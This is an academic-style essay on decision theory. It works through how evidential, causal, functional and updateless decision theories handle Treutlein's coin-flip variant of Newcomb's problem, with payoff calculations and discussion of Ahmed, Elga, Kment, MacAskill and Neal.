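The double stroke, a notation from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is the only change from EDT's formula. Under EDT, the agent treats an act as something she has just learned, while under CDT she considers what would happen if she performed it. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference with a watch. If someone learns that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex, she has evidence that she is rich, but buying the Rolex would make her poorer because it costs more.

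If an agent is certain that her acts have no influence on some fact, supposing an act leaves the probability of that fact where it was. The coin fell long before the created agent chooses, so P(heads // one-boxing) and P(heads // two-boxing) both equal P(heads), which is ½ if she has learned nothing further. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through almost the same case, a box that holds £1,000,000 or nothing depending on a coin toss, and gives each amount a probability of ½ on the supposition that you take the box. So

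C(one-boxing) = ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $0 = $500,000,

C(two-boxing) = ½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $501,000.

The two figures measure how good each act would be, given the agent's uncertainty about what is already in the box. Causal decision theorists accept that neither figure is a forecast of what she will take home.

### The same advice at every credence

The probability of ½ turns out not to matter. Let h be the agent's credence in heads. Then

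C(one-boxing) = h × $1,000,000,

C(two-boxing) = h × $1,001,000 + (1 − h) × $1,000 = h × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever h is. Price (2011) gives the same algebra for Newcomb's problem in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*.

| Credence in heads | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|
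| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent who knows that she follows CDT can predict that she will two-box. If she trusts Omega, she concludes that the coin fell tails, and her credence in heads drops from ½ to 0. She now compares $0 from one-boxing with $1,000 from two-boxing. She expects far less money than before, but still prefers two-boxing by the same $1,000. An agent who feels herself leaning towards one-boxing becomes confident that the coin fell heads, and CDT then recommends two-boxing because it would bring her $1,001,000. If she follows that recommendation, she was wrong about the coin, which in fact fell tails.

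In some other cases, CDT's advice changes as the agent makes a decision. In Death in Damascus, another case from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a man learns that Death has predicted where he will be tomorrow and is coming for him there. Once he decides to flee to Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is waiting there, so staying in Damascus looks better. If he decides to stay, the reverse happens. The created agent doesn't have this problem, and CDT would still recommend two-boxing if her beliefs about the coin were corrected.

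### The dominance argument

She can also reach the same answer without probabilities, using the principle of dominance. Price's version says roughly that you should prefer one act to another if it is guaranteed to leave you no worse off and may leave you better off, and if your choice between them makes no difference to the facts that determine your payoff. In the coin flip case, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty, and her choice does not affect which it is.

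EDT and CDT disagree about whether the condition about making no difference is met, as they did in the case of the student who skips revision. The created agent's choice has no causal effect on the coin, but it determines what she should believe about how the coin landed. A one-boxer can therefore accept the principle but deny that it applies here.

A related argument, which goes back to Nozick, is meant to avoid this impasse. Suppose that a friend saw the coin land and can signal to the agent which choice would pay her more. The friend would signal "both" after heads, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, and would also signal "both" after tails. The agent already knows what the signal will be, so she may as well act on it without waiting. EDT fares badly here because it can recommend paying to avoid such information. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist would pay £100,000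 to stop the predictor from revealing what is in the box, because she foresees that she would take both boxes once she knew, and taking both is bad news.

The argument is weaker when Omega never errs. After heads, the friend recommends something no heads agent has ever done. If the friend also knew how Omega had built the agent, she would know what the agent was going to do, and it is unclear what useful advice she could then give. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, makes this point about an observer called Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of your choice. If determinism is true, Fred already knows what you will choose, so it no longer makes sense to ask which choice would be better news to him.

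### Combinations that Omega rules out

CDT assigns $501,000 to two-boxing, but $500,500 of that comes from the combination of heads and two-boxing, which never occurs. The problem remains even when the agent is certain how the coin fell. A causal decision theorist who has concluded that it fell tails correctly values two-boxing at $1,000, but she compares it with one-boxing when the box is empty, which also never occurs.

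Treutlein arrived at this complaint in the discussion under his post. He first suggested that causal thinking conflicts with determinism because it detaches an act from its causes, though he granted that all decision theories must consider impossible hypotheses. A commenter replied that every decision theory assumes the agent could take any of the available acts, and that causal influence is compatible with determinism, since a thermostat influences a room's temperature even though its sensor determines what it does. Treutlein accepted the thermostat point and narrowed his complaint. He wrote that CDT combines states of the world with acts the agent would not take in those states, whereas an agent using EDT chooses between whole histories, each of which is at least consistent. He added that this was probably a weak point and did not bear on which theory was right.

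He may have conceded too much. Every theory has to evaluate acts that the agent will not perform. An evidential decision theorist who is about to one-box still has to ask what two-boxing would be worth, and her answer is $1,000, because she considers two-boxing only in combination with tails. A causal decision theorist also considers it in combination with heads. Evaluating an act one won't perform doesn't require considering that second combination, so including it needs a separate defence.

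This complaint no longer applies if Omega sometimes errs after both heads and tails. Even if it errs only once in a thousand creations, all four combinations sometimes occur, so CDT gives no weight to anything impossible, yet it still recommends two-boxing.

### Ahmed's bets on the past

The same difficulty appears in academic philosophy in a case that doesn't involve Omega. Ahmed devised a bet about whether the past has determined how the agent will bet. The agent can raise her arm or keep it down, and she is certain that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together determine which she will do.

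| | The past determines that her arm stays down | The past determines that she raises it |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Let p be her credence that the past determines that her arm stays down. She cannot affect the past, so CDT uses p for both acts. Raising her arm has an expected value of 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down 11p − 10, so CDT recommends raising it, by a margin of $9 whatever the value of p. But everyone who raises an arm loses $1 and everyone who doesn't wins $1, so EDT recommends keeping it down.

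Kment (2023), in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT but that Ahmed's cases support EDT. In Ahmed's bet on the past, raising one's arm amounts to betting that one is not making that very bet. The verdict on Ahmed's cases matters for the coin flip case because Kment has no general sympathy for EDT. The bet on the past is also similar in structure to the coin flip case. In both, one act is dominant (better in every state), each state goes with only one act, and people who take the dominant act always do worse.

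Treutlein says that "Arif Ahmed 2014" contains a case somewhat like his own, but doesn't say which. The bet on the past is a good candidate, since it appears in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, published that year. He could mean something else, because the book contains other cases about determinism and Ahmed also published an article on decision theory, "Dicing with Death", in 2014.

A causal decision theorist can explain where the unwinnable $10 comes from. According to Kment, causal theorists who rely on counterfactuals usually follow David Lewis's account. Suppose determinism is true and the agent keeps her arm down. Lewis holds that if she had raised it, the past would have been the same until shortly before, when a small "miracle", a local breach of the laws, would have sent her arm up. Yesterday's state would still have been one that determines a lowered arm, so she would have won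 $10. Likewise, if a heads agent had taken both boxes, the coin would still have landed heads, the box would still have been full, and Omega's design would have failed this once. The $1,001,000 therefore has a clear meaning, but this doesn't settle whether a rational agent should give weight to what a miracle would bring her.

This treatment of counterfactuals leads to a stranger result in another of Ahmed's cases. Someone is confident that a deterministic theory is true and, when asked whether it is, wants only to answer correctly. Suppose she would be right to say "yes". Had she said "no", the past would have been the same, so a law would have failed, the theory would have been false, and "no" would have been right. So saying "no" is never worth less than saying "yes", however confident she is of the theory.

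Some defenders of CDT blame the account of counterfactuals. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that foreknowledge of the consequences of one's choice creates no new problems for CDT, and that some of the supposed problems are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition. In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, McNamara (2024) also argues that CDT is not chiefly at fault. One rival account of counterfactuals keeps the laws intact and lets the past differ slightly. It handles both of Ahmed's cases, but Kment constructs a matching bet on what the laws imply given yesterday's actual state, and the account fails there in the same way.

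### Elga's proof

A better account of supposition may not be enough. Causal decision theorists want to accept two claims. The first is that if you are confident of a deterministic theory and care only about speaking the truth, you must say "yes" when someone asks whether the theory is true. The second is that if two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, you must take two boxes. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that causal decision theorists can't accept both.

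Fusco presents the proof using two problems in which the agent either raises her hand or keeps it down. D is the theory she is confident of, and H is a description of the past that, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. In one problem, she bets on D by raising her hand and against D by keeping it down. The other is a Newcomb problem, in which raising her hand is one-boxing. She receives $1,000,000 if H is true, and a further $1,000 if she keeps her hand down, whether or not H is true. Elga assumes that no supposition gives any probability to the impossible combinations, in which D is true but she does the opposite of what D and the past imply.

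Suppose she bets on D because D has a 90% probability of being true if she raises her hand and only a 10% probability of being false if she doesn't. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, so H is at least 90% probable on the supposition that she raises it. If she keeps her hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so H is at most 10% probable on the supposition that she doesn't raise it. In the Newcomb problem, one-boxing is then worth at least $900,000 and two-boxing at most $101,000. Whatever the percentages, anyone who prefers to bet on D must treat H as more likely if she raises her hand than if she doesn't, and must then one-box if the side prize is small enough.

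The result applies to every theory that evaluates acts by supposing them, whether as news or as interventions. In the published version of *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (*Analysis*, 2022), Elga concludes that causal decision theorists must either answer "no" to one of the questions or abandon theories of this kind.

Fusco replies by rejecting the proof's assumption that the agent brings the same initial credences to both problems. On Skyrms's account of deliberation, an agent's credences shift as she leans towards an act, so she may end up with different credences when she leans towards raising her hand than when she leans towards keeping it down. The same probabilities then don't have to justify both choices. The created agent's credence in heads also shifts in this way, but this can't change what CDT recommends, because the gap between her options is $1,000 at every credence.

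### Ways out for a causal theorist

In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021), Toby Solomon argues that an agent can assign no sensible utility to an act paired with a past that rules it out, because the combination is inconsistent. Yet the reasoning behind two-boxing gives some of these combinations a positive probability. Multiplying that probability by an undefined utility leaves the act's expected utility undefined.

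Whether this happens in the coin flip case depends on how one describes the states. If the state is "the coin fell heads and the box is full", two-boxing is consistent with it and pays $1,001,000. If the state is "the coin fell heads and Omega has made it impossible for her to take both boxes", two-boxing contradicts it, so there is no payoff to put in the table. The problem doesn't show up in the usual payoff table because its states specify only whether the box is full.

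Solomon sees three ways out, each with a drawback. The agent can assume in every case that her choice is not predetermined, let impossible outcomes count, or give up the reasoning that supports two-boxing unconditionally. The second option is the standard practice that produced the $501,000, and it gives the wrong results in Ahmed's cases.

James Joyce holds that if the past fixes an agent's act, she faces no real choice, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that it does not. The created agent would then two-box as before. Kment objects with a case in which someone chooses between two bets. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false, while a bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone nearly certain of determinism should ignore the possibility that it is true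 and bet against it to win $1.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson tried to keep two-boxing and still get Ahmed's cases right. In their "selective" version of CDT, an agent evaluating an act ignores any outcome if she is certain that reaching it by that act would break the actual laws. She then scales up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes. In the bet on the past, she ignores winning by raising her arm and losing by keeping it down. Raising her arm is then worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1, so she keeps it down.

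If the laws and the way Omega made the agent together make it impossible for a heads agent to take both boxes, the same rule seems to exclude both the $1,001,000 for two-boxing on heads and the $0 for one-boxing on tails. That leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that selective CDT preserves universal two-boxing, and here it appears to recommend one-boxing.

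Kment adds a case in which selective CDT still gives bad advice. Someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60% chance of tails. If the agent raises her arm, she wins $1 if the coin landed heads or the past determines that her arm stays down. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if the coin landed tails and the past determines that her arm stays down. People who raise their arm win only if the coin landed heads, which happens 40% of the time, while people who keep it down win 60% of the time. But winning and losing are both possible with either act, so the selective rule deletes nothing. If the agent's credence that the past determines a lowered arm is p, the expected value of raising it is 0.4 + 0.6p dollars and that of keeping it down is 0.6p dollars, so selective CDT recommends raising it.

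Williamson and Sandgren's later, law-abiding approach changes the counterfactuals instead. On one variant, the agent holds both the past and the laws fixed when she supposes an act, even if the act is impossible given both. This gives the right answer about the deterministic theory but does not by itself solve the bet on the past. According to Kment, combining it with the selective rule does not help with the 60% coin.

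### A causal theory limited to what the coin allows

Kment gives up the claim that an agent should always two-box. On his theory, the agent holds fixed the facts her decision does not affect, as a causal theorist should, but evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts.

In the coin flip case with a perfect match, one-boxing is compatible only with heads. The agent discards tails and divides by the probability that is left, so heads gets ½ ÷ ½ = 1. Two-boxing is compatible only with tails, which gets 1 in the same way. Writing K for the value of an act on this theory,

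K(one-boxing) = 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000,

K(two-boxing) = 1 × $1,000 = $1,000.

These figures match EDT's exactly because each result of the toss permits only one act. She therefore one-boxes in every case in which one-boxing is possible, so assuming that she can one-box is equivalent to assuming that she does. Kment proves that his theory agrees with EDT whenever the agent is certain that facts beyond her influence settle her act, and that it agrees with ordinary CDT when she is certain that those facts leave every act possible.

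This makes the advice depend on more than how often the coin and the act match. Suppose they match 99% of the time and the exceptions come from pure chance at the moment of choice. Both acts are then possible after either toss, so she discards nothing, and the values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Suppose instead that the exceptions come from a hidden fault that Omega's workshop builds into 1% of agents, making them do the opposite of what the coin dictates. One-boxing is compatible with heads and no fault (49.5% of creations) or with tails and a fault (0.5%). Heads therefore has a probability of 99% for one-boxing and, by the same reasoning, 1% for two-boxing, so the values are $990,000 and $11,000 respectively. Records of past creations would look the same in both versions, yet the theory recommends two-boxing in the first and one-boxing in the second.

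Kment discusses a jump of the same size in Newcomb's problem. He replies that it is unsurprising if we evaluate each act on the assumption that it is possible, because the probabilities given that assumption also jump. This explains the jump, but it will not reassure someone who two-boxes because the money is already either in the box or not, since that is true in both versions.

An agent may also be unsure whether Omega has fixed her act. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that her act is fixed to match the coin, and 50% likely that it is open and unrelated to the coin. One-boxing is possible in all the open cases but in only half of the fixed ones, so on the assumption that it is possible, the fixed cases have a weight of ¼ ÷ (¼ + ½), or one third. The same holds for two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth about $667,000 and two-boxing about $334,000. With these payoffs, a causal theorist who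 adopts Kment's view will one-box as long as she thinks the probability that her act is fixed is more than about 0.2%.

### What the restriction costs

Kment has to give up dominance as a general principle. He applies it only to states whose probability is the same whichever act the agent assumes to be possible. This excludes heads, whose probability is 1 if one-boxing is possible and 0 if two-boxing is. He defends the restriction by arguing that unrestricted dominance already gives the wrong answer in the bet on the past, where raising one's arm dominates.

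Many causal theorists think this is too much to give up. Price quotes Lewis, who favours taking the extra $1,000 however good the predictor is, because the agent's choice doesn't affect whether she gets the million. A theorist who adopts the restriction must one-box in Newcomb's problem whenever she is certain that the past settles her act, even though one-boxing does nothing to put the million in the box.

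Price proposes a different resolution, in which causal beliefs depend on the conditional credences that EDT uses. In the most supernatural Newcomb problems, the agent would then consider her choice causally relevant to the contents of the box, so CDT would also recommend one-boxing. Price expects experts to suspect that this is a verbal trick. Under this proposal, the created agent would have to regard her choice as influencing a coin toss that happened before she existed.

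The restriction also changes the advice about smoking. In Schwarz's Smoking Lesion 2, carriers of the gene always smoke. With the figures used earlier, 10% of people are carriers, and the probability of escaping cancer is 1% for carriers and 99% for everyone else. If the gene makes abstaining impossible and non-carriers are free to do either, abstaining is compatible only with lacking the gene, so the restricted theory values it at $990,000. Smoking is compatible with having or lacking the gene, so the agent keeps her 10% credence that she is a carrier, and smoking is worth $893,000. Ordinary CDT values abstaining at $892,000 and so recommends smoking. The restricted theory recommends giving up a harmless pleasure, which Schwarz thought was plainly bad advice when EDT gave it.

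## What functional decision theory recommends

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends two-boxing in the coin flip case. If Omega instead fills the opaque box only after simulating the agent's choice, FDT recommends one-boxing, even though every agent leaves with the same amount of money as in the original case. Treutlein found this change hard to make sense of, and William MacAskill has raised a similar objection to FDT in general.

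### The procedure

An agent who follows CDT evaluates an act by changing it in her model of the world and seeing what else changes. An agent who follows FDT instead changes the output of her decision procedure, the rules that take her from her beliefs and goals to an act. Yudkowsky and Soares formalise this in four steps.

1. She adds a node to her causal graph for the output of her decision procedure, given what she knows. She draws arrows from it to everything that depends on that output, including her own act and the forecast of any predictor who runs or simulates the procedure.
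2. She sets the node to one-boxing, disregarding whatever would normally determine its value.
3. She updates everything the arrows lead to and leaves the rest of the graph as it was.
4. She calculates the expected payoff, does the same for two-boxing, and chooses the output with the higher figure.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation these arrows represent "subjunctive dependence". If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are working on the same sum, their answers are related in this way. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

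### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, setting the output to one-boxing gives a 99% probability that the opaque box is full, and setting it to two-boxing gives 1%. Writing F for the expected payoff under FDT,

F(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

F(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who knows she will one-box should still leave the other $1,000, even though she is already 99% sure that the box is full. They reason that to imagine herself two-boxing, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output. The predictor's model of that procedure would then have given the same different output, and the box would probably be empty.

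For the smoking lesion, they first have to specify how the lesion affects the agent's choice. They suppose that it changes her preferences, so that smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and costs her $1 if she doesn't. She can't tell which preferences she has. In effect, she might be running either of two procedures, one for each set of preferences. The lesion determines which procedure controls her act, and neither procedure has an arrow to the cancer.

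Suppose she is running the procedure that likes smoking, and let p be her probability that she has the lesion. If that procedure outputs "smoke", she gains $1,000 with the lesion and nothing without it, because without the lesion the other procedure would be in control. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000, which is $100 if 10% of people have the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not put much weight on this result. They point out that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so an EDT agent among them who believed in the correlation would be relying on false statistics. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They also give a simpler reason to think the problem differs from Newcomb's. A CDT agent would bind herself to one-box if she could do so before the predictor made its forecast, because this would cause the million to be there.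 She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, however early the offer came, because this would not prevent cancer.

### Applying it to the coin flip

In the graph for the coin flip case, no arrow runs from the agent's procedure to the opaque box. As Treutlein puts it, the coin is not itself a decision algorithm, so the agent cannot determine how it lands. Setting her output therefore leaves the probability of heads at ½, and FDT gives the same expected payoffs as CDT, $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

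These figures assume that the agent's procedure would control her act whichever way the coin fell. If Omega installs different procedures after heads and tails, setting the output of her own procedure changes what happens after only one of the two results. By the method Yudkowsky and Soares use for the lesion, two-boxing would then be better by $500 instead of $1,000.

The creation rule matters more. Under override, the output of the agent's procedure has no effect. Both outputs are worth $500,500, so FDT is indifferent between them. If the hard-coded instruction failed in one creation out of a hundred, two-boxing would be worth $10 more.

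If Omega assigns the agent a decision theory based on the coin flip, an agent who knows that she follows FDT can infer that the coin fell tails, because Omega would not assign a two-boxing theory after heads. She would get $0 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so she two-boxes. A commenter on Treutlein's post argued that running EDT would not have helped her, because after tails Omega would have made her a two-boxer in some other way.

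Selection by choice is less straightforward, because an agent's choice may determine whether she is created at all. This complication has mainly come up in discussions of UDT, and it is not included in the figures above.

### Treutlein's second version

In Treutlein's second version of the case, Omega again tosses the coin and creates the agent to match, but it simulates her decision before deciding whether to fill the opaque box. Omega puts the million in the box if the simulated agent one-boxes and leaves it empty if she two-boxes. The real agent then chooses.

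The box now depends on the agent's procedure. If she sets her output to one-boxing, the simulation one-boxes too, and Omega fills the box whichever way the coin fell. If she sets it to two-boxing, Omega leaves the box empty. So

F(one-boxing) = ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000,

F(two-boxing) = ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $1,000.

FDT now recommends one-boxing by a margin of $999,000. When the override applies, the two outputs are still worth the same, because the simulated agent also has the hard-coded instruction.

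Treutlein presented this as a puzzle about UDT, which he thought would probably one-box here even if it two-boxed in the original case. The puzzle applies equally to FDT. Every agent still acts as the coin dictates and leaves with the same money. The correlation between act and payoff is exactly what it was, and Treutlein found it confusing that the best decision should be different. The simulation doesn't even tell Omega anything new. Omega built the agent and saw the coin, so it could skip the simulation and every box would have the same contents. EDT recommends one-boxing in both versions. (Heighn would dismiss the puzzle, since he thinks that neither version is a decision problem.)

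The payoffs are the same, however, only for the combinations of coin and act that occur.

| Coin | Act | Original case pays | Simulation version pays | Does it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Heads | Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Never |
| Tails | One-boxing | $0 | $1,000,000 | Never |
| Tails | Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 | Yes |

If Omega sometimes fails to match the agent to the coin, the average payoff differs between the original case and the simulation version. Suppose again that every heads agent one-boxes and that 99% of tails agents do too. In the original case, half of all boxes are full, and the average payoff is $500,005. In the simulation version, every one-boxer finds a full box, and the average is $995,005. A teacher who persuaded a two-boxing tails agent to one-box would cost the agent $1,000 in the original case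 and earn her $999,000 in the simulation version.

So the two versions are different situations, even though their records look identical when Omega never errs. Treutlein can reply that Omega never does err, and that an agent has no reason to care about combinations that never occur. But FDT gives weight to one of these combinations, since half of the $1,000,000 it assigns to one-boxing in the simulation version comes from a tails agent who one-boxes and finds a full box. CDT's $501,000 for two-boxing raised the same difficulty.

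### What differs in the causal graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a more exact way to state the difference. An ordinary causal graph of a decision has a node for the agent's act. A mechanised graph adds a node for her decision rule, which determines how she acts, and a similar node for every other variable. On this account, EDT conditions on the act, as if the agent had observed it. CDT sets the act from outside, and FDT sets the decision rule.

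In the original case, the graph has an arrow from the coin to the decision rule and another from the coin to the box. In the simulation version, Omega's simulation connects the rule to the box, and there is no direct arrow from the coin to the box.

| Theory | What the agent does in her model | Original case: one-boxing / two-boxing | Simulation version: one-boxing / two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
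| EDT | Conditions on her act | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |
| CDT | Sets her act | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| FDT | Sets her decision rule | $500,000 / $501,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |

In both versions, we can infer the rule from an observed act, and the contents of the box from the rule. If we instead set the act, it no longer depends on the rule, so it carries no information about the box in either version. If we set the rule, it no longer depends on the coin. In the original case, only the coin connected the rule to the box, so the two become independent. In the simulation version, the rule still affects the box through the simulation.

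An experiment could distinguish the original case from the simulation version. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could learn the effects of decision rules by assigning them to agents at random and recording what happens. Suppose an experimenter did this to Omega's agents just after their creation, before any simulation. In the original case, one-boxers and two-boxers would each find a full box half the time. In the simulation version, every one-boxer would find a full box and every two-boxer an empty one. Observing any number of Omega's agents without changing their decision rules would not reveal this difference.

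The experiment also shows that the simulation version needs only ordinary causation, not a link like the one between calculators on opposite sides of the world. Omega simulates the agent after building her, so a physical change to her design would change the simulation's result. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish this physical causation from the logical kind that FDT relies on elsewhere, for example when two people with identical source code face a prisoners' dilemma. They say FDT has an "epistemic problem" in those cases, because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find out what depends logically on her procedure. The simulation version avoids this problem.

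But a defender of EDT can ask why the experiment should matter to the agent, since no experimenter will change her rule and the coin has already determined it. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for imagining a different act while keeping the decision procedure's output the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong answer to a sum. In the original case, FDT imagines a different output while keeping the coin result the same, although an agent with that output would have been built only if the coin had landed the other way.

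A defender of FDT can answer that the coin determines which procedure Omega installs but doesn't affect what that procedure outputs, just as tossing a coin to choose between two calculators doesn't affect arithmetic. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the agent should ignore the evidence her output provides about the toss, which is where EDT and FDT disagree.

### MacAskill's objection

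The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT gives too much weight to how a prediction is made. Someone can predict whether a person will one-box without running anything like her decision procedure. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might know only where she comes from. On the most natural reading of FDT, this correlation is merely statistical and she should two-box. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a choice are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

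MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes abruptly. He imagines a physical process, S, that causes people to have one-boxing tendencies and also causes money to be in the opaque box. If S does this directly, as the lesion causes cancer, FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that another agent inspects S, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and puts the money in the box. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT will now want to one-box, because the agent is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that the agent's involvement should matter so much. There are also intermediate cases, such as an agent who inspects S but only partly understands what it does, and somewhere among them FDT must switch from one recommendation to the other.

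The original coin flip case suggests that his presumption is too quick. The coin corresponds to S, and Omega is an agent who looks at it and fills the box based on how it fell. FDT still recommends two-boxing, because Omega can see how the coin fell without consulting anyone's decision procedure. So an intermediary who only reads a sign doesn't have to change FDT's advice. The objection is harder to answer under selection by choice, where Omega still fills the box by looking at the coin but has also worked out what the agent will choose, in order to build the right agent.

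Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its initial appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper contains material for a reply about abruptness. They say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence between her choice and the prediction without eliminating it, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees. A similar calculation for the coin flip shows how this could work. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability d that Omega filled the box by simulating her, and otherwise that it went by the coin. Then

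F(one-boxing) = d × $1,000,000 + (1 − d) × $500,000,

F(two-boxing) = d × $1,000 + (1 − d) × $501,000.

One-boxing is better when d is greater than 0.001. At d = 0.001, both options are worth $500,500. At d = 0.01, one-boxing is worth $505,000 and two-boxing $496,000. The recommendation switches abruptly at the threshold even though the values change smoothly. Any theory that compares expected payoffs must switch somewhere. EDT, for example, switches to two-boxing when the probability that the coin and the act match falls below 50.05%.

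This deals with an agent who is unsure which process Omega used. In MacAskill's harder cases, the process is halfway between a sign and a simulation, and a defender of functional decision theory needs an account of how much it depends on the agent's procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is even a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would show it. Whether the two calculators compute the same thing depends on what the minus sign means in that country.

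Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a related difficulty about the second step. If an agent's decision procedure outputs two-boxing, the supposition that it outputs one-boxing is mathematically false, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. The agent could infer that the box would be full, or empty, or that it would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for handling such suppositions, but they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

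Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who one-boxes, which could at least be true. This works well in the simulation version, since Omega would simulate such a person and fill the box. In the original case, it is unclear what the supposition involves. Omega makes that kind of person only after heads, so if the agent imagines how she came to be one, she will suppose that the coin landed heads. She would then one-box in both versions, as EDT recommends. To get FDT's answer, she has to suppose that she is a one-boxer while holding the result of the coin flip fixed.

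### The agent who might be the simulation

Neal's recent defence of CDT, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), also recommends different acts depending on how the predictor works. He argues that an agent should two-box when the predictor relies on categories such as nationality and one-box when it simulates her thoughts. In one of his examples, the predictor works in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians and is right 80% of the time. It might be using church membership, library records or bowling scores. A participant can't know which, but Neal argues that she would do better by taking both boxes on every possible explanation of the predictor's accuracy. If he is right, Demski's suggestion is less of a problem for FDT than MacAskill thinks.

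Neal's argument about simulation starts from a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious and have the same experiences. A participant who knows that the predictor works this way can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one, so she gives each a probability of ½. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. The expected gain from one-boxing is

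½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same calculation applies to Treutlein's simulation version if the created agent can't tell whether Omega is still simulating her. CDT would then recommend two-boxing in the original case and one-boxing in the simulation version, as FDT does. The CDT figures in the table above assume that she knows she is real. If Neal is right, the change of advice that puzzled Treutlein doesn't require FDT, because a simulated agent's choice causes Omega to fill the box or leave it empty.

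The argument depends on two conditions that FDT doesn't need. First, the simulated agent must care how much money the real one gets. Otherwise she should decide as if she were real, and CDT then recommends two-boxing. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care. Second, the simulation must be conscious. If it isn't, an agent who has experiences knows she is real, and Neal would treat the prediction like one based on categories, though he doesn't argue for this.

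Neal has a further case that is close to the original coin flip. Everyone has the same beliefs and the same desire to smoke, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people adopt a decision rule, perhaps CDT, that recommends smoking. Nobody has a special craving to notice, so the tickle defence doesn't apply and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks that one should smoke. He asks whether people who learned that good decision-makers get cancer more often than bad ones would try to avoid cancer by deciding badly. He accepts that these are intuitive judgements and that an advocate of EDT may not share them.

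Anyone who does share them has a reason to two-box in the original case, where the coin plays the same role as the lesion. But Neal's analogy assumes that the smokers are making the right decision, and an advocate of EDT would say that the people who abstain are.

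## What updateless decision theory recommends

Some LessWrong writers think updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends two-boxing in the coin flip case and others think it recommends one-boxing. Treutlein considers both readings. A UDT agent chooses a policy rather than a single act, but since she never observes the coin, her policy is either to one-box or to two-box. Two-boxing is better if that policy controls only her act. The dispute is over whether it also determines if Omega creates her, which would make one-boxing better, at least for an agent who cares about her own money.

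### Starting from a clean slate

Treutlein's first guess was that a UDT agent two-boxes. He quotes AlephNeil, another LessWrong writer, on the smoking lesion. AlephNeil supposes that the lesion makes people smoke without changing what they want, which he says can only mean that it wrote part of an agent's source code before she had any control over it. On his account, a UDT agent deletes this partial code and chooses what code to write from scratch. The correlation between the lesion and smoking depended on the deleted code, so she ignores the correlation and smokes. In the coin flip case, the same agent would ignore the correlation between the coin and her act. The probability of heads would be ½ under either policy, so she would two-box to get the extra $1,000, as an FDT agent does.

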